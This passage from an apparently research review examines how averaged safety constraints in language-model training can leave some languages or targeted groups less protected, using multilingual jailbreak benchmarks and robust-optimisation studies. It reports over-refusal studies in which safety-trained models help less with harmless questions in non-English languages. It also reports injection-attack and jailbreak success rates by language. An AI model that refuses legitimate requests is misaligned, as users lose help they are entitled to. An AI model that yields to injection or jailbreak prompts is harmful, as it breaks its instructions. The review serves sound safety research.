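The researchers compared Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF on Llama3.2-3B at five limits on the average, from 0 to −12. Safe RLHF met the three loosest limits but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. Each result comes from a single run. GPT-4 also compared the two methods on 100 prompts. It judged HC-RLHF less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29, and more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30.

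To check the guarantee, the researchers trained a smaller model 30 times with an allowed failure rate of 10%. No run returned a model with an average above the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But every candidate model passed the held-out test, so the researchers never saw the test catch an unsafe model.

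The guarantee also depends on users sending the same mix of prompts as in training. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts rare in training may become more common later. If a small group with a high harm rate began to use the model more, the average could exceed the limit without any change to the model.

### When tightening destroys performance

A stricter limit is useful only if a model can meet it and still do its job. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) studied this with simulated robots. Each episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and its cost is the number of safety violations, such as touching a hazard or exceeding a speed limit. The budget is an average cost of 25 per episode. After training, they ran each robot for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the worst ten.

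In three navigation tasks, this worst-decile cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The paper's title fits only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, because the other eight also broke the average limit. In the exception, the average cost was 19 and the worst-decile cost was 139, so the worst tenth of episodes produced about 73% of all violations. That robot also largely failed at its task, with a return (total task reward) of 2.9, while the best algorithms scored about 25.

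Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail within budget. Over 38 training runs on two navigation tasks, they used four kinds of stricter constraint:

- They trained a predictor of future violations and told the robot to put safety first wherever it expected one.
- They gave the robot a running count of its remaining budget and penalised it for overspending.
- They adjusted the multiplier according to the worst recent episodes instead of the average.
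- They predicted the distribution of future costs for each action and penalised its upper tail.

On the first task, all four methods failed in the same way, losing most of their performance without making the worst decile safe. As the penalty grew, the return fell towards zero, while the worst-decile cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. The last two methods failed similarly on the second task, where the worst-decile cost remained between 200 and 420.

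The results were different for locomotion, where a simulated body has to move without exceeding a speed limit. On the two tasks with the worst initial tails, several methods, including an ordinary averaged constraint trained with a lower budget, brought the worst-decile cost within budget and kept the return high. A tail-aware method was therefore sufficient on these tasks but not necessary.

The researchers propose that tail control works when the robot can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. Such episodes were frequent in locomotion, but in navigation, safe episodes either achieved little or happened too rarely to control the worst tenth. This explanation fits the results, although the researchers note that the failed runs do not isolate a cause.

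Unlike the robots, language models can usually refuse. They are therefore more likely to be able to meet a strict limit, but they may do so by refusing. If a model can write safe and useful answers in English but rarely in Zulu, a strict limit on Zulu could leave Zulu speakers with little except refusals. This would look like success if only harm rates were measured, so an experiment on worst-group limits would also need to measure helpfulness in each group.

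### The missing breakdown

None of these six studies reports harm by language or user group in its main results. Such breakdowns don't apply to the robot studies. Among the language-model studies, the closest substitutes are one breakdown by type of harm and another by test set.

Chittepu and colleagues compare HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF in eight categories, including insults, social bias and privacy, and find that HC-RLHF does at least as well in each. The percentages they report are consistent with 83 prompts in total, or about ten per category. The categories describe what a prompt asks for, and an insult prompt could target anyone, so good results in every category don't establish that the model protects each targeted group.

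The breakdown by Peng and colleagues gives GPT-4o's judgements on five sets of prompts. These are the shares of safe answers for the models trained from Alpaca-7B:

| Prompts | Number | Safe RLHF | Stepwise method | Rectified Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF test set (sample) | 100 | 81.0% | 69.0% | 94.0% |
| Physical safety | 100 | 22.0% | 33.0% | 49.0% |
| Hateful speech | 178 | 42.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
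| Controversial topics | 40 | 50.0% | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| Malicious instructions | 100 | 66.3% | 61.2% | 84.7% |

Rectified Policy Optimization has the best overall safety rate, but its answers were safe 94% of the time on one set and 49% on another. On controversial topics it did worse than the stepwise method. With only 40 prompts, the difference is about five answers and may be chance. Even so, a breakdown by language could reveal similar reversals that an overall rate would hide.

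Reducing a model's overall rate of unsafe answers also lowers the highest rate that a large enough group could face. On the Safe RLHF test set, 3.9% of answers were unsafe with Rectified Policy Optimization, compared with 9.4% with Safe RLHF. For a group that accounts for 10% of the prompts, the highest possible rate of unsafe answers therefore falls from 94% to 39%. For a group that accounts for 3%, it is 100% with either method, and the published totals don't show whether the improvement helped that group, harmed it or made no difference to it.

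All the language-model studies took their safety data from BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, two closely related datasets. A group missing from both would be missing from the safety training in every study, so the studies aren't five independent tests of how stricter limits affect small groups. Adding group labels to the existing tests wouldn't be enough to measure those effects. Entesari and Fazlyab's 700 test prompts would contain about seven from a group with a 1% share, too few to distinguish reliably between a harm rate of 10% and one of 40%.

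## Training experiments across languages and groups

Unlike the previous experiments, studies of multilingual safety training break down their results by language. They don't train under an averaged constraint, but they show that training that lowers the average failure rate often doesn't lower the rate in every language.

The fine-tuning experiment mentioned earlier, by Qin and colleagues, raised the failure rate in Javanese. They trained Qwen-3-8B on safety-related questions in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, paired with safe answers written by GPT-4o. They then tested the model in those four languages and six others, using two sets of harmful prompts. The first, MultiJail, has 315 prompts per language, checked by native speakers. The second has 500 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, translated from English by GPT-4o. The failure rate below is the percentage of responses that GPT-4o judged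 unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant).

| Language | In training data | MultiJail, before | MultiJail, after | PKU-SafeRLHF, before | PKU-SafeRLHF, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 13.7 | 4.4 | 13.0 | 7.0 |
| Chinese | Yes | 6.3 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Arabic | Yes | 12.7 | 3.8 | 13.4 | 9.2 |
| Bengali | Yes | 22.2 | 8.9 | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Italian | No | 14.0 | 6.0 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
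| Vietnamese | No | 10.5 | 4.8 | 15.0 | 10.2 |
| Korean | No | 13.3 | 5.7 | 15.4 | 7.2 |
| Thai | No | 9.5 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 5.4 |
| Swahili | No | 94.9 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| Javanese | No | 19.7 | 35.9 | 18.0 | 16.6 |
| Average | | 21.7 | 17.1 | 22.1 | 19.0 |

On MultiJail, eight languages improved, and their average failure rate dropped from 12.8% to 4.8%. In Javanese, failures rose from 62 to 113 out of 315. In Swahili, nearly every response failed both before and after training.

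The ten-language average gives each language a weight of 10%. If Swahili and Javanese each had a weight of 1%, and the other eight languages split the rest equally, the average would have dropped from 13.7% to 6.1%. The rise in Javanese would have added only 0.16 points.

Whether a language was in the training data explains little of this pattern. On MultiJail, the four trained languages improved from an average of 13.7% to 4.9%. Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai, which were not in the data, improved almost as much, from 11.8% to 4.8%. How well the model knows a language may matter more. On a multilingual knowledge test, Qwen-3-8B originally scored 72% in Italian, 68% in Korean and 43% in Swahili. Fine-tuning cut the Swahili score to 29%, little better than guessing among four options. (The test doesn't include Javanese.)

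The Javanese rate also rose under training methods other than supervised fine-tuning. Qin and colleagues compared their own method with nine others, and all nine lowered Qwen-3-8B's average on MultiJail but raised its Javanese rate, in some cases by only a few prompts. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, all nine lowered the Javanese rate.

Other models gave different results. Fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B on the same data cut its failure rate in Javanese on MultiJail from 39% to 6%, but its general knowledge score also fell from 48% to 18%. Fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B lowered the failure rate in eight languages but raised it from 51% to 96% in Thai and from 32% to 95% in Swahili. A developer therefore can't tell in advance which languages will get worse, and has to measure each one.

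### Harmful or incoherent

The failure rate counts invalid responses as well as unsafe ones, so a rate of 95% in Swahili does not mean that 95% of the answers were harmful. Qin and colleagues report the two separately only for models trained with their own method. After that training, Qwen-3-8B still failed on 67.6% of the Swahili prompts in MultiJail, but only 6.7% of its responses were unsafe, while 61% were invalid.

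In one example from the paper, the original model misread a question about sexual exploitation as one about wedding money, then repeated a meaningless phrase. The model trained with the paper's method recognised the harmful request while reasoning in English, but its Swahili answer was still nonsense. Most of the original model's 95% was therefore probably incoherent text too, which would mean Swahili speakers got useless answers more often than dangerous ones, but the split between the two is missing for that model.

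Removing the invalid Swahili responses lowers the average for Qin and colleagues' method from 10.0% to 3.9% and makes Javanese the worst language, at 16.8%. Javanese would then account for about 43% of the remaining failures with 10% of the prompts. Qin and colleagues state that invalid responses are negligible outside Swahili on the Qwen models, so the rise in Javanese failures after fine-tuning was probably a rise in harmful answers.

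Judging error is harder to rule out. Five annotators checked 1,956 responses and agreed with GPT-4o more than 97% of the time, but they read machine translations into English, and all the responses came from models trained with the new method. Two other AI judges scored the PKU-SafeRLHF responses and generally found lower failure rates, but the reported comparison doesn't include MultiJail, where the Javanese rate rose.

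Differences between studies suggest how much the treatment of incoherent answers matters. Three groups tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MultiJail's Swahili prompts before any further training. Qin and colleagues report a failure rate of 99%, *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 56%, and *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 31%. Their English figures are 7%, 4% and 7%, respectively. The model wrote coherent English, so a rule about incoherent answers would make little difference to those figures. In Swahili, such a rule could move the result by tens of points, which could change whether the model meets a limit set for Swahili speakers.

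### Borrowing safety from English

Collecting safe and unsafe answers in every language is expensive, and machine translation makes the data noisy. Several methods instead use the model's behaviour in English as a guide for other languages.

*MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the reward gap, which measures how strongly a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one. For each prompt, the gap is the log-probability the model gives the safe answer, divided by that answer's length, minus the same figure for the unsafe answer. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English, but only 0.04 in Bengali and 0.05 in Swahili. Attacks succeeded on 9% of English prompts and on more than half of those in the other two languages.

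MPO training pushes the gap in each target language towards the original model's gap for the same prompt in English. The loss is the squared difference between the two gaps, so doubling a prompt's distance from its target doubles its gradient. A second term keeps the model's internal representations of English prompts close to their original values, to prevent damage in English.

The researchers trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on only 100 examples, translated into six languages. Its average failure rate on MultiJail fell from 31.9% to 6.0%, and its Swahili rate fell from 37.8% to 10.8%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same examples also lowered the average, to 22.3%, but the Swahili rate rose slightly, to 39.4%. Swahili was in the training data in both cases, so including a language does not by itself ensure that its failure rate falls.

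In their tests of individual components, removing the term that protects English lowered the average rate from 6.0% to 4.9% but raised the rate for Swahili, the weakest language, from 10.8% to 13.3%.

Qin and colleagues use self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that is given more information. The copy, called the teacher, receives a harmful prompt in, say, Bengali, along with its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The model being trained, called the student, receives only the Bengali prompt. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next word closer to the teacher's. It gives extra weight to words that the teacher assigns a high probability and the student a low one, because these words often determine whether the answer is a refusal. The method requires translated prompts but no ready-made answers.

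On LLaMA-3-8B, the method cut the average rate on MultiJail from 21.2% to 2.0%. The two weakest languages improved too, though neither was in the training data. Swahili fell from 69.5% to 4.1% and Javanese from 39.4% to 5.1%. Scores on the knowledge test stayed the same. On Qwen-3-8B, the Javanese rate fell only from 19.7% to 16.8%. The teacher can only pass on what the model already does in English, and the student still has to write the answer in the weaker language.

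Yang and colleagues look for the layer of a language model where a prompt's language matters least. The model processes text in successive layers, each of which represents the prompt as a long list of numbers. Prompts in the same language have similar representations in the early and late layers, while translations of the same question have similar representations in the middle layers. The researchers choose the layer where grouping by meaning exceeds grouping by language by the widest margin, and train a small classifier on it to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then train the model to use the classifier's output when it answers.

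LASA's safety data was only in English, Chinese and Korean. On MultiJail, LASA cut LLaMA-3.1-8B's average failure rate from 21% to 1.7%, and its Swahili rate from 46% to 8%. The comparison methods protected Swahili much less. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, KTO, a standard method, cut the average from 12.5% to 7.8%, but the Swahili rate rose from 56% to 57%. LASA lowered the Swahili rate to 13%. On a second set of prompts, however, Qwen2.5-7B trained with LASA still had failure rates of 25% in Swahili and 16% in Bengali, compared with an average of 5.6%.

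Bu and colleagues combine English training with a requirement that the model represent translations similarly. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on English preference data using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers without a separate reward model. The average share of safe responses in ten languages rose from 59.6% to 66.4%. The share rose from 93% to 99% in English and from 6.1% to 7.2% in Swahili.

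They then repeated the training with an extra loss. For each prompt, this loss measures how far the model's representations of the prompt's translations are from pointing in a single direction. Reducing it brings the representations for all the languages closer to the same direction at once. With this addition, every language reached at least 91% safe responses, and Swahili reached 92.8%. General ability outside English fell slightly, with accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test dropping from 55.2% to 52.7%.

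The table compares average and Swahili failure rates on MultiJail. For Bu and colleagues, the training data included Swahili prompts but no Swahili answers.

| Method and model | Swahili in training | Average, before and after | Swahili, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, LLaMA-3.1-8B (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes | 31.9 → 22.3 | 37.8 → 39.4 |
| MPO, LLaMA-3.1-8B (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes | 31.9 → 6.0 | 37.8 → 10.8 |
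| Self-distillation, LLaMA-3-8B (Qin and colleagues) | No | 21.2 → 2.0 | 69.5 → 4.1 |
| Self-distillation, Qwen-3-8B (Qin and colleagues) | No | 21.7 → 10.0 | 94.9 → 67.6 |
| LASA, LLaMA-3.1-8B (Yang and colleagues) | No | 21.0 → 1.7 | 46.0 → 8.0 |
| LASA, Qwen2.5-7B (Yang and colleagues) | No | 12.5 → 2.5 | 56.0 → 13.0 |
| DPO with extra loss, Qwen2.5-7B (Bu and colleagues) | Prompts only | 12.7 → 0.6 | 30.8 → 0.6 |

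The table can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies use different models and apparently score incoherent answers differently. Results for the same method also vary between studies. When Qin and colleagues applied MPO to Qwen-3-8B without any Swahili data, the average rate fell to 12.4%, but the Swahili rate fell only from 95% to 72%, and the Javanese rate rose from 20% to 23%. Still, the table shows that large gains for a weak language are possible without a set of answers in that language.

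### A reward model at chance

A reward or cost model may be unable to judge answers in the language being trained, a problem that methods borrowing from English avoid. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) machine-translated an English dataset of human preferences into other languages and trained one reward model on all of it. On average, the model gave the higher score to the answer people had preferred 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, such as Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. Guessing would give 50%. A technique for strengthening reward models raised the two figures to 65.9% and 49.9%.

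Harmful responses became more common after reinforcement learning with this reward model. Before it, a LLaMA-2-7B model fine-tuned on translated safe answers responded harmfully to 57.4% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 70.6% in low-resource ones. Afterwards, the rates were 66.0% and 78.0%.

A cost model that did no better than chance would be worse than no cost model. In the earlier two-group example, the starting model answers the smaller group's prompts harmfully 40% of the time. If harm brings no extra reward and λ is 2, an accurate cost model reduces that rate to about 8%. If the cost model instead gives the higher cost to the harmful answer on half the prompts and to the harmless answer on the other half, the rate falls to 8% on the first half and rises to 83% on the second, which raises the group's average from 40% to about 46%.

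The 49–50% figure may not hold for low-resource languages in general, because it comes from a small, English-centred model from 2023, and poor translation may have spoiled some of the answer pairs used to test it. In the Ukrainian example from Zhou and colleagues, a newer reward model still ranked the better answer first. But LLaMA-3.1, which is also more recent, barely distinguished safe from unsafe answers in Bengali and Swahili, where Zhao and colleagues measured reward gaps of 0.04 and 0.05.

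Shen and colleagues trace the problem to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text with little material in low-resource languages. Their alignment data was balanced across languages, so a shortage of it can't explain the gap. They also fine-tuned a version of the model that had been trained on more multilingual text, and the harmful-response rate in low-resource languages fell from 70.6% to 68.2%. It fell by the same 2.4 points in high-resource languages, so the extra text did not narrow the gap. The pretraining explanation is plausible, but this experiment gives it little support.

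### Training for the worst-off group

A more direct approach is to make training focus on whichever group does worst. Researchers have adapted Group DRO and other distributionally robust methods to preference data, and *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) sorts several of them by the kind of change they guard against. Group robust preference optimisation (Ramesh et al., 2024) guards against changes in the mix of groups, and *TPO* places a robust form of RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) in the same tradition. Two robust versions of DPO (Xu et al., 2025) place an ambiguity set around the whole distribution of preferences. Other versions deal with noisy data or labels.

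TPO protects against changes in the group shares up to a chosen radius, shifts of each prompt's internal representation in the most damaging direction, and mistaken preference labels. Training minimises the worst average loss over all three.

The group part gives a small group only limited protection. The radius is the largest total share that can move from some groups to others. With a radius of 0.05, a group with 1% of the data can have a weight of at most 6%. If the worst average loss were 1, that group's own loss could be nearly 17, compared with 100 under an ordinary average. Protecting the group equally would need a radius of 0.99.

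The allowance for mistaken labels can work against safety. If up to 10% of labels may be wrong, the loss is lowest when the model gives the preferred answer a 90% chance of being better, and it rises if the model becomes more confident. That is sensible for matters of taste, but when the two answers are a refusal and instructions for serious harm, a developer wants the model to be much surer. MPO instead pushes the model towards a larger gap between the two answers.

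Jian and Yang also prove a bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one. The bound shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of examples in the smallest group, so halving it takes about 16 times as many examples from that group. They report that TPO matches or beats ordinary and robust DPO under several kinds of change.

All these methods work with preferences, and TPO's objective doesn't limit the rate of harm. If every pair has one safe and one unsafe answer, reducing a group's loss should also make harm less likely for that group. But if the pairs differ in style or length instead, the group with the highest loss may just have tastes that are hard to satisfy.

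Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) study groups of this second kind in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*. They argue that a common reinforcement learning method favours majority tastes, and they propose comparing each answer's reward with past rewards for users with similar preferences. In a test of movie recommendations, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.8%. This is overall accuracy in predicting people's choices, so it doesn't measure protection for a minority, let alone protection from harm.

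The language results also show a risk in applying Group DRO directly to safety. Suppose a developer used the failure rates of the fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B as losses, with equal starting weights and a step size of 1. If the rates stayed the same, Swahili's weight after ten rounds would be more than 400 times Javanese's. Training would concentrate on Swahili, which the model can barely write, and neglect Javanese, where failures had increased. Counting incoherent answers separately from harmful ones would avoid this.

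### Prompts unlike the training data

Good results on one set of prompts may not carry over to another set in the same language. Zhao and colleagues tested their fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1 model on two sets of harmful Swahili prompts. After fine-tuning, the failure rate fell from 48.6% to 17.3% on AdvBench-X but rose from 37.8% to 39.4% on MultiJail. A developer who used only AdvBench-X would have concluded that fine-tuning had solved most of the problem for Swahili speakers.

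How far safety carries over also seems to depend on how well the model understands the new prompts. Yang and colleagues trained LASA's classifier on English, Chinese and Korean and tested it in Swahili on Qwen2.5 models. The classifier separated harmful Swahili prompts from harmless ones more accurately in models that scored higher on general knowledge in Swahili, though the gains shrank as scores rose. The curve they fitted to these results matches them almost perfectly, but it has three adjustable parameters and describes one family of models, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

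Another test used prompts in which emoji replaced some of the words. When the emoji closely matched the words they stood for, LASA cut the failure rate from 29% to 3%. When a reader had to work out the meaning in several steps, LASA cut the rate only from 33% to 11%, while ORPO, a simpler training method, brought it down to 4%. LASA relies on the harmful meaning being visible in one middle layer, and it may not appear there if it takes several steps to infer.

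Yang and colleagues studied only prompts that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Ordinary users also ask harmless questions that look dangerous, and the earlier work on hard negatives found that a model's internal signal of harm is much worse at separating such prompts from harmful ones in low-resource languages. LASA's low failure rate in Swahili therefore doesn't show how often LASA would make a model refuse a Swahili speaker's legitimate question.

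## Tests of released models

Outsiders rarely know which limit a developer used in training or which prompts the developer averaged over. They can still test the finished model and break down the results by language or by targeted community. Four recent studies did this and all found uneven protection, but their results differ on who is less protected.

### Two models in ten languages

Government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere jointly tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for "Model A" and "Model B" without revealing which is which. The full English set has 699 prompts, and the institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts across nine other languages. The prompts cover privacy, intellectual property, violent crime,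 non-violent crime and injection attacks, which try to make a model ignore its instructions. An AI judge assessed each response, and human annotators checked its verdict and overrode it when they disagreed.

The main measure is the acceptability rate, the percentage of responses that are safe and relevant. It averaged 85.1% for Model A and 73.7% for Model B. In every language it stayed within about 10–15% of the English rate. A gap of that size can mean a large difference in harm. If 90% of responses were acceptable in English and 80% in another language, speakers of the other language would get twice as many unacceptable ones.

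Results vary more between languages than the overall rates suggest. For each language, the table lists how often the judge and the annotators disagreed and a finding from that language's analysis.

| Language | Judge and annotators disagreed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Injection attacks succeeded 63.7% of the time on one model (English: 26.3%) and 33% on the other (English: 23%) |
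| Telugu | 15.0% | One model wrote over 75% of its responses in English |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | 65% and 67% of responses to injection attacks were acceptable |
| Farsi | 8.9% | In 21 of 496 cases, the English response was acceptable and the Farsi one was not |
| French | 8.3% | Average gap to English of about 1 point |
| Korean | 6.7% | 98 injection attacks succeeded only in Korean, 29 only in English |
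| Swahili | 5% or less | Results for the two models were up to 31 points apart |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | No marked difference from English |
| Malay | 5% or less | Safeguards generally weaker than in English |

English was not always the safest language. On privacy, its acceptability rate was about 8% below that of the best other language for Model A and about 14% below for Model B.

Results are also hard to compare across languages, because the institutes didn't use the same prompts in every language. The Farsi test had 248 prompts and the Cantonese test 148, and neither included injection attacks, where safeguards outside English were weakest. The good results in Farsi and Cantonese may partly reflect an easier test.

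Another difficulty is that models often switched languages. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. In Telugu, the annotator marked many responses as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the prompt. Qin and colleagues counted such responses as failures, so the same irrelevant answer can count as safe in one study and unsafe in another.

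### Harm that the judge missed

In the Japanese test, one model gave 400 responses to prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property. Annotators rated 81 of them unacceptable, but the judge flagged only 41 of those. For the other model, annotators rated 30 responses unacceptable and the judge flagged 11 of them. The judge never flagged a response that the annotators accepted, so all its errors on acceptability made the models look safer. A developer who relied on the judge would have measured a harm rate of about 10% for the first model instead of 20%.

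The judge's most common mistake was to accept a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. It also rejected some Swahili responses that the annotators considered safe. In another case, it reached different verdicts on two similar stories about a man who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The man had a Western name in the English story and an Afghan name in the Farsi one.

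*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), an earlier summary of the same exercise, describes the automated results as fairly similar across languages. Expert reviewers then found errors in several languages, especially Telugu and Farsi. Without this human check, the institutes might have concluded that the languages barely differed.

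The percentages in the table probably don't all measure missed harm, though. The French team reports that the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases and disagreed more often about whether a response was a refusal. The French figure of 8.3% may therefore be mostly disagreements about refusals.

The human verdicts have weaknesses too. A single annotator assessed all the Farsi responses, and another assessed all the Telugu ones. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw a response again. Annotators could also see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

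### Models that are less safe in English

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most of the models at four settings that vary how randomly the model picks its words, making 61 configurations in all. Each configuration answered the 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages, and GPT-5.2 judged the roughly 1.9 million responses.

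English had the highest rate of unsafe responses of all ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok, all four DeepSeek and two of the five Claude configurations. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

Many of the 22 configurations are the same model at different settings, so they aren't independent cases. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models. Qin and colleagues' Qwen-3-8B model, before any extra training, also failed more often in English than in Chinese or Thai.

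The difference was largest for Grok. Its configurations gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of English prompts, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. To check whether the lower rates arose because Grok had failed to understand the prompts, the researchers used another model to look for signs of incomprehension. It found them in about 4% of Javanese responses and under 2% of Swahili and Bengali ones. After the researchers removed these responses, the English rate was still at least 6 percentage points higher than the others.

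Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a second collection of prompts, XSafety. English was again the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations, so the pattern is unlikely to come from some peculiarity of MultiJail. But eight of the Grok configurations no longer showed it, and eight GPT configurations now did. A model's least safe language can therefore change with the prompts.

English was the least safe language on MultiJail when averaged over all 61 configurations, although in 39 of them some other language was less safe. Grok makes up 16 of the 61 configurations and adds about 5.8 points to the English average, but only 3.2 to the Bengali one.

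### Prompt, language or both

A raw failure rate doesn't explain why a model failed. Zhang and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Here the test-takers are model configurations, the questions are prompts, and a correct answer is a safe response. The method models the logarithm of the odds of a safe response as

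a × [(general safety + adjustment for the language) − (prompt difficulty + language difficulty + prompt-specific gap)].

General safety is a property of the model, and the adjustment is how much safer or less safe that model is in a particular language. Prompt difficulty is how hard it is to respond safely to the English version of a prompt. Language difficulty applies to every prompt in a language, and the prompt-specific gap is any further difficulty one prompt has in that language. The factor a measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, the adjustment, the language difficulty and the gap are all zero.

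Suppose a is 1, a model's general safety is 3 and a prompt's difficulty is 1. The log-odds of a safe response are then 2, so the model responds safely to the English prompt 88% of the time. If Swahili has a language difficulty of 0.5 and the model needs no adjustment, the rate in Swahili is 82%. If this prompt also has a gap of 1.5 in Swahili, the rate falls to 50%.

The data alone can't separate all these parts. If we add 1 to a language's difficulty and subtract 1 from every prompt's gap in that language, the predictions stay the same. The researchers therefore choose 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty seems to change least between languages, and hold their gaps close to zero. They also assume that most other gaps are small.

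In a simulation where half of the prompts had a gap, and every gap made the prompt harder, 60% of the anchors the method picked were affected prompts, more than random selection would give. In simulations closer to the real data, the method picked fewer affected prompts than random selection would.

There is a similar ambiguity about who is underprotected. If we add the same amount to a language's difficulty and to every model's adjustment for that language, the predictions again stay the same. So if all models respond less safely in Swahili, we can't tell from the responses whether Swahili is inherently harder or whether every developer trained too little on it. The researchers' statistical assumptions determine how much of the problem is attributed to each cause.

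In Javanese, 44% of the 275 non-anchor prompts were harder to answer safely than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Language and type of harm together explained only about 8% of the variation in the prompts' differences in difficulty from English, so most of it was specific to single prompts. A separate limit for each language would therefore still average over prompts with very different risks.

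Zhang and colleagues also report that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes such as theft and weapons crimes. The result for theft depends heavily on one prompt, about starting a car without its key, which accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps. Among the 100 largest gaps, theft has the highest average, at 4.0. Without those seven entries, its average would be about 2.1, lower than that of most other categories.

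Some prompts were mistranslated, including that one, whose Bengali version asks how to warm up a car. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated prompts and found noticeable problems in 11%. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in gaps overall, but severe mistranslations were unusually common among the largest gaps.

Small tests are less reliable in low-resource languages, where models more often gave a safe response to a prompt on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. The joint exercise analysed only one response per prompt from each model, so its results are probably least stable for the languages of most concern. Measured failure rates also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge.

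### The community under attack

Both studies define groups by the language of the prompt. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the communities that a prompt targets. Its benchmark, MiJaBench, contains 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese that try to get a model to produce hateful text about one of 16 groups, including Black people, Muslims, women, immigrants and people with disabilities. Each group has about 2,000 prompts in each language it appears in. The researchers gave the prompts to 14 models, 12 of them open-weight and from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and collected 615,454 responses.

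The tests measured the defence rate, the share of responses that an AI judge rated safe. Within a single model, this rate differed by up to 42% depending on the group under attack. For example, a model might refuse to write abuse about Black people but agree to write it about people with disabilities.

A difference of that size would barely change an overall score. The English part of MiJaBench covers 13 groups, each with about the same number of prompts. If a model's defence rate were 42 points lower for one group than for the other 12, its overall rate would be about 3 points lower than if all 13 were equally protected. The difference would be even harder to find in most collections. Brito and colleagues point out that widely used safety datasets sort prompts by type of harm and put all attacks on identity under one label. One of their examples is BeaverTails, which supplied safety data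 for the experiments with stricter limits.

Larger models had higher average defence rates but also wider gaps between groups. Extra training on some groups made a model with only about a billion parameters safer for groups left out of that training, so model size doesn't seem to be the obstacle to equal protection.

Part of the 42% may come from the prompts. The researchers used the same attack methods equally often for every group, so uneven use of those methods can't explain it. However, they built the prompts from existing hateful statements, using a different set for each group. If the statements about one group are more openly hateful, models will recognise them more easily. Changing only the group's name in each prompt would remove this difference, but the researchers wanted statements that reflect how people actually insult each group. An insult based on a stereotype about one community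 often makes no sense when aimed at another.

### Less help with harmless questions

A model can also fail a group by being too cautious. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured how much safety training reduces usefulness in different languages. They compared four released models with edited copies that seldom refuse anything. They gave both versions harmless questions that look dangerous and used GPT-5-mini to judge which answer was more helpful, presenting each pair in both orders.

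The researchers call the edited copy's win rate the Safety Cost, which is unrelated to the scores of a cost model. At 50%, neither version is more helpful overall, and a higher figure means the copy without safeguards gives better answers. They sampled 100 questions from each of three datasets and translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. With English, that makes 1,800 questions and 7,200 pairs of answers.

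The final column of the table includes only pairs in which the two answers were of similar length, since judges may favour longer ones.

| Model | Edited copy's win rate in English | Average in the other five languages | Difference in points | Difference at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 18% | 37% | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28% | 39% | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 51% | +0.6 | −0.4 |
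| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 47% | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that users of other languages consistently lose more for the sake of safety than English speakers do. Only the results for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 clearly support this. Llama-3.3 shows almost no difference on average, and English speakers lose the most with Qwen3.

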